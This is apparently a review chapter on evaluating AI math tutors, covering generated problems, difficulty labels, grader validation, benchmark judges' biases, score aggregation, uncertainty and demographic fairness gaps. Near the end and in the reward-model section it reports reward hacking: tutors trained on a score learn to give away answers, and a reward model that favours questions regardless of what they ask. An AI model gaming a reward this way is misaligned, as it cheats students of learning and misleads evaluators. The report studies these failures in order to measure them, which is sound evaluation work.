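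The teachers reported no mathematical errors in the final versions, but students called the math unclear in eighteen comments, and one pointed out that making eight sushi rolls a minute was "kinda absurd." When a tutor model writes a problem in the middle of a session, no teacher is there to catch such flaws before the student sees them.

In *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance* (2026), 18 students with excellent math scores compared derivatives problems written by experts with ones written by a generation system, without knowing the source of each. They preferred the system's problems for innovation and, by a small margin, the experts' problems for coverage of the topic. They did not rate whether the difficulty would suit a particular learner, and students this strong may not notice what would confuse weaker students.

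Human-written problems aren't flawless either. In one from the collection that *EDUMATH* uses for comparison, jawbreakers come in packages of 8, Sarah ate 20, and the student must find how many she has left. The stored answer, 4, is correct only if she bought exactly three packages. KMP-Bench's judge should fail this problem for relying on an unstated assumption. An evaluator who uses such strict rules should also apply them to some textbook problems to learn what a good score is.

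### Checking difficulty on real students

The difficulty label a model gives its own problem may be worthless. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite to write multiple-choice questions for two data science courses, with equal numbers labeled easy, medium and hard. They gave 311 of them to 54 students, who did not see the labels, and collected 7,888 answers. The correlation between a question's label and the share of students who got it wrong was 0.06. Questions with harder labels were longer and contained more numbers, but students did not find them noticeably harder.

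About 70% of the questions were never answered incorrectly, which left little variation for any label to predict, so the result may understate how well labels predict difficulty in general. But it also means that many of the questions labeled "hard" were too easy for everyone who answered them, and a tutor that relied on the labels could not have detected this.

*EDUMATH* includes a small check with younger students. Teachers screened all the worksheets first. In one school, 82 fourth graders solved 70.6% of the generated problems and 68.2% of the human-written ones. In another, 12 students who were getting extra help in math solved 13 of 19 generated problems and 14 of 19 human-written ones. Most students preferred the generated problems, usually because they liked the topic. The results suggest that the generated problems were about as hard as ordinary ones on average, but they don't show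 that each problem was right for the student who got it.

Estimates of a problem's difficulty normally come from students' answers, but a tutor can't test a new problem on a class before using it. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) calls this the "cold-start" problem. As a possible substitute, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) estimates difficulty from the answers of simulated students at four skill levels and compares the estimates with real data from a US national math assessment. The paper also points out that difficulty depends on who answers, so a problem doesn't have one correct difficulty label. For example, 1/4 + 1/5 is hard for a student who has never seen a common denominator but routine for one who has just solved three such sums.

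### Tying the problem to the conversation

To test whether a practice problem fits the student, an evaluator must give the tutor model information about the student. *DeepTutor* (2026), a tutoring system, uses a learner profile, updated after each interaction, to write problems that target the learner's gaps. KMP-Bench's generation task provides only the seed problem. KMP-Dialogue's grading of practice takes the student into account, but it scores a whole tutor turn against a reference reply.

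The evaluation should also include a student's response between the two new problems. KMP-Bench requires the second similar problem to be harder than the seed, regardless of how a student would have done on the first. An evaluator could add a student's attempt at the first problem, correct in half the cases and wrong in the rest. A harder problem makes sense after a correct answer, but probably not after a wrong one such as 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9. The tutor should then be free to return to the mistake instead of setting another problem.

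If the student has shown a particular misunderstanding, the new problem should reveal whether it is still there. For example, some students think that a decimal with more digits is always larger. Such a student will correctly say that 0.35 is larger than 0.2, so that problem would not reveal the mistake, but comparing 0.35 with 0.4 would. An evaluator can check this automatically by applying the student's wrong rule to the new problem and failing the problem if the rule gives the right answer.

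Teachers could judge how well a problem fits a student overall without agreeing on a difficulty scale. The evaluator would have the tutor write one problem for each of two students who started from the same seed, then show teachers both conversations and both problems in random order. If the teachers can't match problems to students more often than chance, the tutor probably isn't adapting its problems to the student. Even if they can, the difficulty may still be wrong, so the evaluator should also give the problems to real students who have made the same mistake and record how many solve them without help.

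## Choosing and checking the graders

When a language model grades thousands of replies, a repeated mistake can change which tutor ranks first, so an evaluator has to test the grader before trusting its scores.

### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | Cost | Main strength | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | The highest per reply | They can judge what a student needs at that moment | They disagree about teaching |
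| Other trained people | Wages and training time | They can apply clearly worded criteria | They may not notice a poor teaching choice |
| Prompted judge | A model call for each grade | It can use a new rubric immediately | It misses subtle moves, and the wording, order or length of the text can sway it |
| Trained classifier | Hundreds or thousands of labeled replies, then very little | It is cheap to rerun and never changes version | It is weak on rare labels and on replies unlike its training data |
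| Reward model | Thousands of pairs of replies, then very little | It can rank open-ended replies | It gives a number without a reason, and may reward the form of a reply |

Zhang and colleagues paid the teachers who annotated TutorMoments $35 to $45 an hour. If a teacher needs three minutes to read a conversation and grade the reply, having two teachers grade 200 replies takes 20 hours and costs $700 to $900. That is affordable as a check on a judge, but not every time a developer changes a prompt. Automatic graders are much cheaper. The reward model in MathTutorBench took about an hour to train on one graphics processor, and running the whole benchmark on GPT-4o-mini cost less than $3.

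### A reward model trained on preferences

A reward model takes a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a single score. Macina and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on about 8,100 pairs of tutor replies, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. About 4,500 pairs came from MRBench, where the preferred reply had more of the desired labels. The other 3,600 came from MathDial, where the preferred reply was a teacher's question that probed or focused the student's thinking and the other was text from the worked solution.

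If the model gives the preferred reply a score of *r*₁ and the other reply a score of *r*₂, the training loss for the pair is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*)))

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. With *m* = 0, scores of 3 for the preferred reply and 1 for the other give a loss of 0.13, while swapping the scores gives 2.13. The margin *m* can be larger for pairs that differ on more criteria, so that the model learns to score their replies further apart. Adding the margin did not improve accuracy.

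Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 novice tutors' replies that expert teachers had rewritten. The model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Prompted judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, did so less than 70% of the time, even when the prompt listed the qualities to look for. Those judges are old, so newer ones may do better. The 84% is probably also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the version of their model that did best on this test.

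Macina and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each of six MRBench criteria and added up the yes/no results. The best three together ranked the expert's reply higher 68% of the time, but the classifier for actionability alone did so 78% of the time. This fits MRBench's finding that novices almost never left the student with a clear next step. A grader can therefore do fairly well on this test by checking only for actionability, which may not distinguish between two capable tutor models.

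One of the paper's examples shows what the reward model can miss. Margaret needs 48 sandwiches, and the student correctly calculates this as 24 × 2. The student then assumes that each sandwich takes two croissants, which doubles the cost. These are the scores for four replies:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Praises the solution and confirms the wrong cost | −4.25 |
| A real teacher says she needs 4 dozen croissants at $8, and asks for 8 × 4 | −1.91 |
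| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Asks how many croissants each sandwich needs | 7.66 |

The last reply directly addresses the mistake. The reply above it asks about a step the student got right, yet it scores almost as high, and the paper describes it as addressing "the exact error step." The model clearly penalizes confirming a wrong answer, but it may reward questions regardless of what they ask about. A developer who trained a tutor to raise this score might get one that asks many questions about the wrong things. Macina and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as reward hacking.

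### How to check a grader

An evaluator can check any automatic grader in the same way:

1. Set aside some conversations that nobody has used to write the judge's prompt or train the classifier. Set aside whole conversations, because replies to the same student have a lot in common.
2. Have at least two people grade the replies separately.
3. Measure how well the people agree on each criterion. If they agree poorly, rewrite the criterion and grade again before testing the judge.
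4. Settle the remaining disagreements to get one reference label for each reply.
5. Run the judge with its final prompt and compare its labels with the reference labels, one criterion at a time.

The order matters because a judge's agreement with people means little if the people don't agree with each other. The evaluator has to repeat the last step after changing the judge's prompt or model version.

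Suppose people and a judge have graded 100 replies on whether the tutor recognized the student's mistake:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: yes** | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| **People: no** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of replies that both graders label the same way, here (88 + 2) / 100, or 90%. A program that always answered "yes" would score higher, agreeing with the people 92% of the time.

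**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. If *a* is the raw agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

By chance, both would answer "yes" with probability 0.92 × 0.94 and "no" with probability 0.08 × 0.06, so *c* is the sum, about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that always answers "yes."

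**Precision** is the share of the judge's "no" labels that are right, 2 of 6 or 0.33. **Recall** is the share of the people's "no" labels that the judge found, 2 of 8 or 0.25. For "yes" labels, precision is 0.94 and recall is 0.96.

**F1** combines precision and recall for one label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.95 for "yes" and 0.29 for "no." **Macro F1** is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.62. Each label counts equally, however rare, so a judge can't get a high macro F1 by ignoring the replies where the tutor failed.

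The table also shows why the set of replies has to be large. With only eight failures, one more correct "no" would raise recall from 0.25 to 0.38. An evaluator can add examples of a rare label, but precision, raw agreement and kappa will no longer describe ordinary conversations. Recall for each label isn't affected, provided the added examples are typical of that label.

### The BEA 2025 shared task

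More than 50 teams entered this competition, and most of them submitted automatic graders for four of the MRBench criteria. Kochmar and colleagues gave the teams 2,476 labeled replies from 300 math conversations to work with, then tested their entries on 1,547 replies from 191 other conversations.

The organizers first measured their own agreement. Six of them labeled the same 83 replies, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.64. They discussed their disagreements before labeling more. An earlier group of four annotators had reached 0.65. Researchers usually call scores like these substantial agreement, but reasonable people still differ on many labels.

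The table compares the best results with those of a program that always gives the most common label. All figures are percentages, and the best accuracy and best macro F1 sometimes come from different teams.

| Criterion | Accuracy: commonest label | Best | Macro F1: commonest label | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 73.6 | 88.0 | 28.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistake location | 58.1 | 76.8 | 24.5 | 59.8 |
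| Providing guidance | 53.1 | 70.5 | 23.1 | 58.3 |
| Actionability | 49.2 | 75.6 | 22.0 | 70.9 |

An accuracy of 88% on mistake identification is less impressive given that a grader can reach 74% without any skill. The middle label, "to some extent," accounts for most of the remaining difficulty. When the organizers merged it with "yes," the best macro F1 rose to 91.9% for mistake identification and 78.6% for guidance. Three of the four replies that every team got wrong had the middle label. The easy cases were clear-cut, such as "That was a very good try!", which every team recognized as giving the student nothing to do.

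No type of grader was best in every category. The best system for mistake identification relied on prompting, while the best for guidance was a trained model with only 7 billion parameters.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may be faults in the human labels. In the conversation that caused the most trouble, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 candies and 21 brownies. The student correctly works out that each person gets 6, 9 and 3, but objects that these numbers aren't the same. GPT-4 replied that the question didn't require them to be the same, and the human annotators gave it a "no" for identifying the mistake. Mistral described the same misunderstanding less clearly, and they gave it a "yes." An evaluator should read the disagreements before treating them all as the judge's errors.

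In a fifth track, teams had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply, and the best system reached a macro F1 of 97.0%. The leading systems could compare the replies to the same student and use each tutor's name only once, which makes the task easier, but the average submission still got 76% to 79% right. Tutors have recognizable styles, so a judge can still be influenced by who wrote a reply even when the names are removed.

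### Newer trained graders: GRADE and FATE

Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, compared 120 setups of five open models on the competition's four criteria. Training mattered most for actionability. Qwen3-14B had a macro F1 of 0.38 with a prompt alone and 0.60 after training on labeled replies. The table compares the best prompted model from the competition with the best all-round trained model:

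| Grader | Identification | Location | Guidance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given examples in its prompt | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Gemma3-12B, trained on labeled replies | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Locating a mistake requires following the student's math, which may explain why the larger model did better on that criterion. An evaluator can use different graders for different criteria.

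Gemma3-27B had the highest score for mistake identification, 0.77. The competition's winning score was 0.718, but the two aren't directly comparable because Bhalerao and colleagues tested on part of the development data, not the competition's test set. For this criterion, they also drew their test examples from a pool that included 200 synthetic replies, which may be easier to grade.

Asking the judge to reason before answering can lower its score. After ordinary training, Qwen3-14B's score for mistake identification fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode, because it started solving the math problem instead of giving a label. Adding synthetic replies to the training data restored the score. Having the same model check those replies before they were used doubled the carbon emissions of producing them, from about 2 to 4 kg of CO₂, without a consistent benefit.

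FATE, the automatic grader that produced the July 2026 scores for Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Al Hannan and colleagues trained it on the competition's 300 development conversations and 1,350 synthetic ones, in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote good, average and poor tutor replies. Adding the synthetic data raised macro F1 from 62.4% to 69.5% for mistake identification and from 49.5% to 61.5% for mistake location, but lowered it from 58.2% to 55.2% for actionability.

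The training data may not be the only cause of these changes. Every accuracy figure from before the synthetic data was added corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 333, but none of the later figures does, so the two sets of results seem to come from different test replies. Al Hannan and colleagues don't describe their test set. They also report a gain of 22.63 percentage points, but the largest gain in their results is 20.42 points.

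FATE's errors on mistake identification also favor the tutor. It labeled 65.1% of the replies that deserved "to some extent" as "yes," up from 50.0% before the synthetic data. If a fifth of a tutor's replies deserved the middle label, this would add 13 points to the tutor's score. The mistake identification scores of 91.5% to 100% that FATE gave commercial models are therefore probably too high. The low actionability scores could be wrong in either direction, because FATE got worse at grading actionability.

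### How the benchmark judges compare with people

In KMP-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each tutor reply with a reference reply. Shi and colleagues had people grade 300 cases from three strong models and found that Gemini gave the same label as the people on 89.8% of the criteria. They don't report kappa. If three quarters of the labels were wins and the rest losses, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa about 0.73, which is good but less striking than 90% agreement.

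The judge and the human graders also ranked different models first. The human graders put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of DeepSeek-V3 by 76.7 to 76.1, while the judge put DeepSeek-V3 ahead by 75.2 to 74.1. Both gaps are tiny, so the two models are probably about equal. Even a judge that agrees with people on nine labels out of ten may be unable to rank models this close together.

Shi and colleagues call the graders human experts, but the reviewers who checked the benchmark's conversation plans were PhD students in computer science. If the same kind of people graded the replies, the 89.8% shows that the judge can apply the written criteria as they do, but not that teachers would agree with its grades.

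Mussabayev and colleagues checked the SIT-Eval judge on synthetic sessions in which they had told the tutor which rule to follow or break. The judge was right in 2,655 of 3,145 cases, or 84.4%. Elsewhere, the paper gives accuracy as 92.6% overall and 81% on a Socratic questioning rule. The 84.4% is the figure to use, because the paper gives the counts behind it and repeats it in the results and conclusion. None of the published results for individual rules matches the 81%.

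The accuracy varied widely by rule:

| Rule | Accuracy | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to emotion | 1.00 | 78 |
| Stay on task | 0.99 | 79 |
| Release information in portions | 0.79 | 381 |
| Do not reveal new information | 0.77 | 666 |
| Explain or adapt | 0.72 | 155 |

The judge was reliable at checking whether the tutor noticed that a student was upset, but much less reliable at deciding whether a hint gave away too much, which is harder and more important in most lessons. The three lowest results fall below the 80% minimum that the paper recommends for each rule. Real tutors may be harder to grade than these synthetic ones, because a model told to break a rule is likely to break it openly.

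Overall, the judge was too strict. It wrongly reported a broken rule 2.36 times as often as it missed one. Assuming half the cases were real violations, it correctly classified about 78% of the replies that followed a rule and 91% of those that broke one.

For TutorMoments, Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with teachers' written descriptions of the same moments. Claude Opus 4.8 had these results on transcripts they had kept out of prompt development:

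| What the judge had to detect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Push for rigor | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Over-scaffolding reported by at least one teacher | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Over-scaffolding reported by at least two teachers | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The judge missed 45% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had described, so a low rigor score may partly reflect these misses. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models did worse as judges, with F1 scores for rigor between 0.56 and 0.57. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than its successor on scaffolding, at 0.95.

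The judge's results for over-scaffolding depend on how many teachers must report it for a case to count. Of every 100 moments the judge flagged, at least one teacher had reported over-scaffolding in 72, and at least two had in 36. The judge finds most of the clear cases, but it also flags many moments that only one teacher, or none, objected to. Those flags matter because over-scaffolding cancels a tutor's credit for anything else it did well.

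All these comparisons used moments from lessons with human tutors, whose turns were short and spoken, but the benchmark applies the judge to longer, written replies from AI tutors. An evaluator should have teachers grade some of those replies as well before relying on small differences between models.

### Judges that favor their own replies, or long ones

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own replies. Mussabayev and colleagues cite research showing that judges have this bias, but that when strong models favor their own answers, those answers are usually better. They expect that making the judge explain each decision reduces the harmful cases, where it favors its own answer even though that answer isn't better.

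The risk is greatest when one model has several roles, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in SIT-Eval and Gemini 2.0 Flash does in KMP-Bench. In TutorMoments, Claude Opus 4.8 is both the judge and a tested tutor, and Claude Opus 4.6, an older version, plays the student.

In SIT-Eval's main results, with Claude as the judge, Claude led Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded these top two tutors, the lead was about five points, though Mussabayev and colleagues say it was unchanged. Either judge may have slightly favored its own family, or Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been more lenient on the rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro often broke. Claude leads with both judges, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. A judge from a third company would be a better check.

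Other results suggest that graders don't always strongly favor models from their own family. In KMP-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its own tutoring 41.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.5. FATE was trained partly on labels written by Claude, yet it ranked Claude last of four tutors. Both benchmarks could still have a bias of a few points, because a model can favor its own style without rating its own replies highest.

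Length bias is a preference for longer replies regardless of what they add. It is a particular problem when grading AI tutors, because a good tutoring reply is often a single question. A judge with this bias may prefer Reply A's full solution to Reply C, which asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. Shi and colleagues tell their judge not to favor a reply for being longer or shorter, but giving that instruction doesn't show that the judge follows it.

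An evaluator can test this by adding a sentence such as "Fractions take practice, and I can see you're working hard on this" to a set of replies and grading them again. The grades for mistake location and actionability should stay the same. When a judge compares two replies, the evaluator should also swap their order and see how often the winner changes. Macina and colleagues randomized the order because they found that prompted judges were sensitive to position.

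### Correcting an observed rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can estimate a tutor's true pass rate. This requires two figures from the hand-graded replies: **sensitivity**, the share of truly passing replies that the judge passes (also called recall for "pass"), and **specificity**, the share of truly failing replies that the judge fails.

Let *p* be the true pass rate. The judge passes some replies correctly and others by mistake, so

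observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge finds that 45% of a tutor's replies leave the student with a clear next step. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.90, which makes it about as strict as SIT-Eval's judge. Then

*p* = (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50

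Out of 100 replies, 50 would truly pass. The judge would pass 40 of those and wrongly pass 5 of the other 50, which gives the observed 45.

The corrected estimate depends on accurate values for sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity were 0.85, the estimate would be 0.46 instead of 0.50. A sensitivity of 0.80 measured on 50 passing replies has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. The formula becomes unstable for a poor judge because the denominator gets close to zero. If it gives a rate below 0 or above 1, the measured error rates probably don't apply to the replies being graded.

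The evaluator should measure these error rates separately for each tutor. In the BEA competition, the teams' graders mislabeled 18% of Phi-3's replies and 20% of GPT-4's, but 37% of the human experts' and 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Suppose a second tutor also has a true pass rate of 50%, but its hints are subtler and the judge recognizes only 60% of the good ones. With the same specificity, its observed rate would be 35%, ten points below the first tutor's. Correcting it with the first tutor's error rates would give an estimate of 36%, still 14 points too low.

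## Combining grades into a score

After grading, an evaluator may have thousands of labels for each tutor and has to combine them into a few numbers that people can compare. Two reasonable ways of combining the same labels can rank the tutors differently.

### Averaging turns or sessions

Suppose a tutor teaches two sessions. One has two tutor turns, both poor, and the other has eight, all good. The share of good turns is 80% over all ten turns, but 50% if we calculate it for each session and then average the two. Averaging over turns gives long sessions more weight, and a tutor can influence how long its sessions last. The session average is usually better for comparing tutors because each student gets a whole session.

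*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) used the reward model from MathTutorBench to score tutors by single reply and by conversation. Averaged over single replies, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.8 and SocraticLM 1.7. Averaged by conversation, SocraticLM still scored 1.7, but Qwen2.5-72B fell to −0.4.

In Scale AI's TutorBench, a sample has between 3 and 39 criteria. If an evaluator pooled all the criteria, the sample with the most criteria could count 13 times as much as the one with the fewest. Scoring each sample first and then averaging the scores gives every sample equal weight.

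### Two tutors with the same average

Imagine that a judge grades two tutors on the five criteria from the fraction rubric. Tutor M passes four criteria in every reply but never gives the student a clear next step. Tutor N passes each criterion in 80% of its replies, and a failure on one criterion doesn't make a failure on another more likely. These are their scores, in percent, under four rules:

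| Rule | Tutor M | Tutor N |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five criteria | 80 | 80 |
| Average, but a reply with wrong math gets zero | 80 | 67 |
| Share of replies that pass all five criteria | 0 | 33 |
| Lowest pass rate on any criterion | 0 | 80 |

The average doesn't show which tutor is better, and the other rules rank them differently. I would not give either to a student, because Tutor M leaves every student without a next step and a fifth of Tutor N's replies contain a false statement about math. M may be easier to fix, since its one fault is consistent and adding a line to its prompt might be enough.

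A sensible compromise is to give a reply no points if it is incorrect, set a minimum pass rate for every other criterion, and publish the separate rates beside any average. This requires a reliable judge. If the judge wrongly reports a math error in 5% of good replies, the tutor loses all its points on those replies, instead of the fifth it would lose if the criteria were averaged.

Some existing scores contain conditions. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training math tutors, gives a session zero on all eight of its dimensions if the tutor didn't complete the teaching. *REAT* (2026) uses a milder rule. Its judge grades each turn from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, and a serious failure caps the grade for the dimension it belongs to. For example, a tutor that asks a question and immediately answers it can't get a high grade for scaffolding. But the cap doesn't affect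 the other four grades, so high grades on those could still make up for the failure in an average.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting dimensions equally is also a choice. Chang and colleagues weight their eight dimensions equally by default, so emotional support counts as much as accuracy. A topic also gets more weight in an average when more measures cover it. *Sherpa* (2026) reports a "Pedagogy Average" over four win rates from MathTutorBench, two for scaffolding and two for following teaching instructions. All four come from the same reward model, so any bias in that model affects the whole average.

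An evaluator can also leave the weighting to the judge. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o graded replies on six yes/no items and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score worked slightly better than the average of the six items, possibly because GPT-4o could decide which items mattered in each conversation. But nobody can see what weights the judge used, or whether it used the same ones for two tutors.

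If the weights are explicit, an evaluator can recalculate the ranking with several other reasonable sets of weights. If two tutors change places, the published score is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

### A penalty for helping too much

*PEBBLE*, a benchmark for short text sessions in four science and math fields, gives each tutor turn a weighted score. A judge grades scaffolding, diagnostic questioning, repair of misconceptions, metacognitive support and emotional support. A penalty then lowers the score if the tutor helps too much.

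The size of such a penalty matters. Take an invented score with five grades from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 0.2. In the session that walked a student through 1/2 + 1/3, the tutor's third turn might get 0.5 for scaffolding, 0.5 for repair and 1 for emotional support:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.4

Reply B ("Nice try, check your work") might get 0.5 for metacognitive support and 1 for emotional support, which combine to 0.3. The over-scaffolding turn scores higher than this without a penalty, but a penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.2. Reply B then scores higher, although it hardly helps the student. The penalty therefore needs a counterpart for too little help, like the one in LearnLM's rubric.

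*PEBBLE* tested eight models in 240 simulated sessions each. The models scored near the maximum for emotional and metacognitive support, but were clearly weak at diagnostic questioning and repairing misconceptions. The two high scores raise every model's total but do little to distinguish one model from another.

The labels on these dimensions don't mean the same thing in every benchmark. Chang and colleagues also grade metacognition, based on whether the tutor gets students to find their own mistakes and explain their thinking, and whether it sums up the method afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 45 out of 100 on metacognition, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.

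### Stating the uncertainty

A published rate is an estimate from a limited number of test items. With a short prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.208 for appropriate rigor on the 260 rigor moments in TutorMoments. If *p* is the rate and *n* the number of moments, then

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.208 × 0.792 / 260) ≈ 0.025

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, or ±0.05, so it runs from 0.16 to 0.26.

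With the longer prompt, Claude Opus scored 0.831 and Claude Sonnet 0.792. If the two rates came from independent sets of moments, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.831 × 0.169 / 260 + 0.792 × 0.208 / 260) ≈ 0.034

The difference of 0.039 is only about 1.1 standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.11, so Sonnet could be the better of the two.

But both models faced the same 260 moments, and an evaluator can use that. Some moments are hard for every tutor and some are easy, and comparing the models moment by moment removes this variation. Only the moments where one succeeded and the other failed affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number where only Opus succeeded and *c* the number where only Sonnet did. Then

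standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The rates correspond to 216 and 206 successes, so *b* − *c* is 10. The two rows below both fit the published rates:

| Only Opus succeeded | Only Sonnet succeeded | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 0.034 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.014 | 2.7 |

In the second row, Opus is very probably better at these moments, but in the first row we can't tell whether it is. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each item, or at least *b* and *c*.

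These formulas also assume that the moments are independent, but they aren't. Zhang and colleagues took the 260 moments from 122 transcripts that teachers had annotated, so they must often have taken several from the same lesson. If a tutor misjudges a quiet student once, it will probably do so again later in that lesson.

The problem is worse when a judge grades every turn of a session. A common approximation is

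effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of graded turns per session and *ρ* is the correlation between turns from the same session. Suppose a judge grades 10 turns in each of 100 sessions and *ρ* is 0.3. The 1,000 turns then carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. For a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±6 points, not ±3.

An evaluator can avoid estimating *ρ* by resampling whole sessions, a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 100 sessions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this a thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two tutors on the same problems, the program should draw problems instead of sessions and keep both tutors' sessions on each one. If several sessions involve the same student, it should draw students.

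These intervals don't account for errors by the judge or faults in the simulated student. They also don't include how much the score would change if the tutor ran again on the same items, which evaluators need repeated runs to measure.

### Differences between groups of students

A tutor that passes 80% of the time overall might pass 90% of the time with one group of students and 70% with another. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests for such gaps by changing only the information the tutor has about the student's background.

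The benchmark, from September 2026, has 907 math problems and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. For each problem, a tutor model teaches the same simulated student several times. The tutor's prompt describes the student differently each time, for example as female or male, native-born or an immigrant, a native speaker of English or not, or from a low-, middle- or high-income family. The student's prompt doesn't change. The session ends when the tutor reveals or confirms the answer, or after ten turns.

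A judge grades every tutor turn on recognizing mistakes, withholding the answer, scaffolding, giving a clear next step and correcting in a suitable tone. A program also counts the tutor's turns, words and questions, and compares how much the tutor and the student write. Three researchers labeled 180 turns to check the judge, which agreed with them 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion.

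Zhao and colleagues then compare the two groups problem by problem. They rank the differences by size and add up the ranks separately for problems where group A got the better score (*W*⁺) and those where group B did (*W*⁻). The effect size is

*r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻)

Suppose group A scores higher than the other group on four problems, by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and lower on a fifth, by 0.2. Ranked from smallest to largest, the differences in A's favor have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 13, and the difference against A has rank 2. So *r* is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73, where 15 is the sum of all the ranks. An *r* of 0 means that neither group has an advantage. It measures how consistent the advantage is, not how large, so a tiny gap in the same direction on every problem would give an *r* of 1.

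The researchers treat a gap of 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter. The largest average gaps were in physics: 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration with DeepSeek-R1-70B, and 0.21 for first language with GPT-5-mini. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller. In math, the largest gaps were in scaffolding and clear next steps, while in physics and chemistry the tone of corrections varied more. Llama-3.1-8B's gap passed 0.10 in only one of 12 combinations of subject and background, compared with seven for Qwen2.5-7B. But when Llama's prompt contained only a name that suggested gender and ethnicity, its average gap in physics reached 0.21.

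The smaller gaps need caution because they ignore the sign, so chance differences don't cancel out. GPT-5-mini had only 150 physics problems, and even a perfectly fair tutor would average about 0.08 on that many, or more if many problems ended in ties. With 500 problems and 450 ties, chance alone would give about 0.11. Chance may also explain part of the contrast between math and the two sciences, which had fewer problems, but DeepSeek's 0.28 is too large to be mostly chance. *EduFair-Bench* calculates intervals for each comparison, which are better evidence than the 0.10 line.

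The averages also don't show which group got the better tutoring, so an evaluator who finds a gap should report its direction and read some of the paired sessions. Shorter sentences may be good teaching for a student who is new to English, but asking fewer guiding questions probably isn't. Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student to avoid exposing real children to biased teaching, and they say that studies with real students should confirm the pattern.

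### Training a tutor on the score

Developers can also use a score as a reward, so that training makes the tutor do more of whatever raises it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way in whole sessions with a simulated student. After each session, the student tried the problem several times, and judges checked the conversation for answer leakage and helpfulness. The reward was

reward = share of the student's answers that are right − *λ* × *v*

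where *v* is 1 if any judge rejected the session and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the penalty. Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student then gets it right every time, while another guides the student, satisfies the judges, and gets a right answer half the time. The first session earns 1 − *λ* and the second earns 0.5, so training favors the first unless *λ* is above 0.5.

The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems. The solve gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the student solved the problem after the session, and leakage is the share of sessions in which the tutor gave away the solution:

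| Tutor | Solve gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

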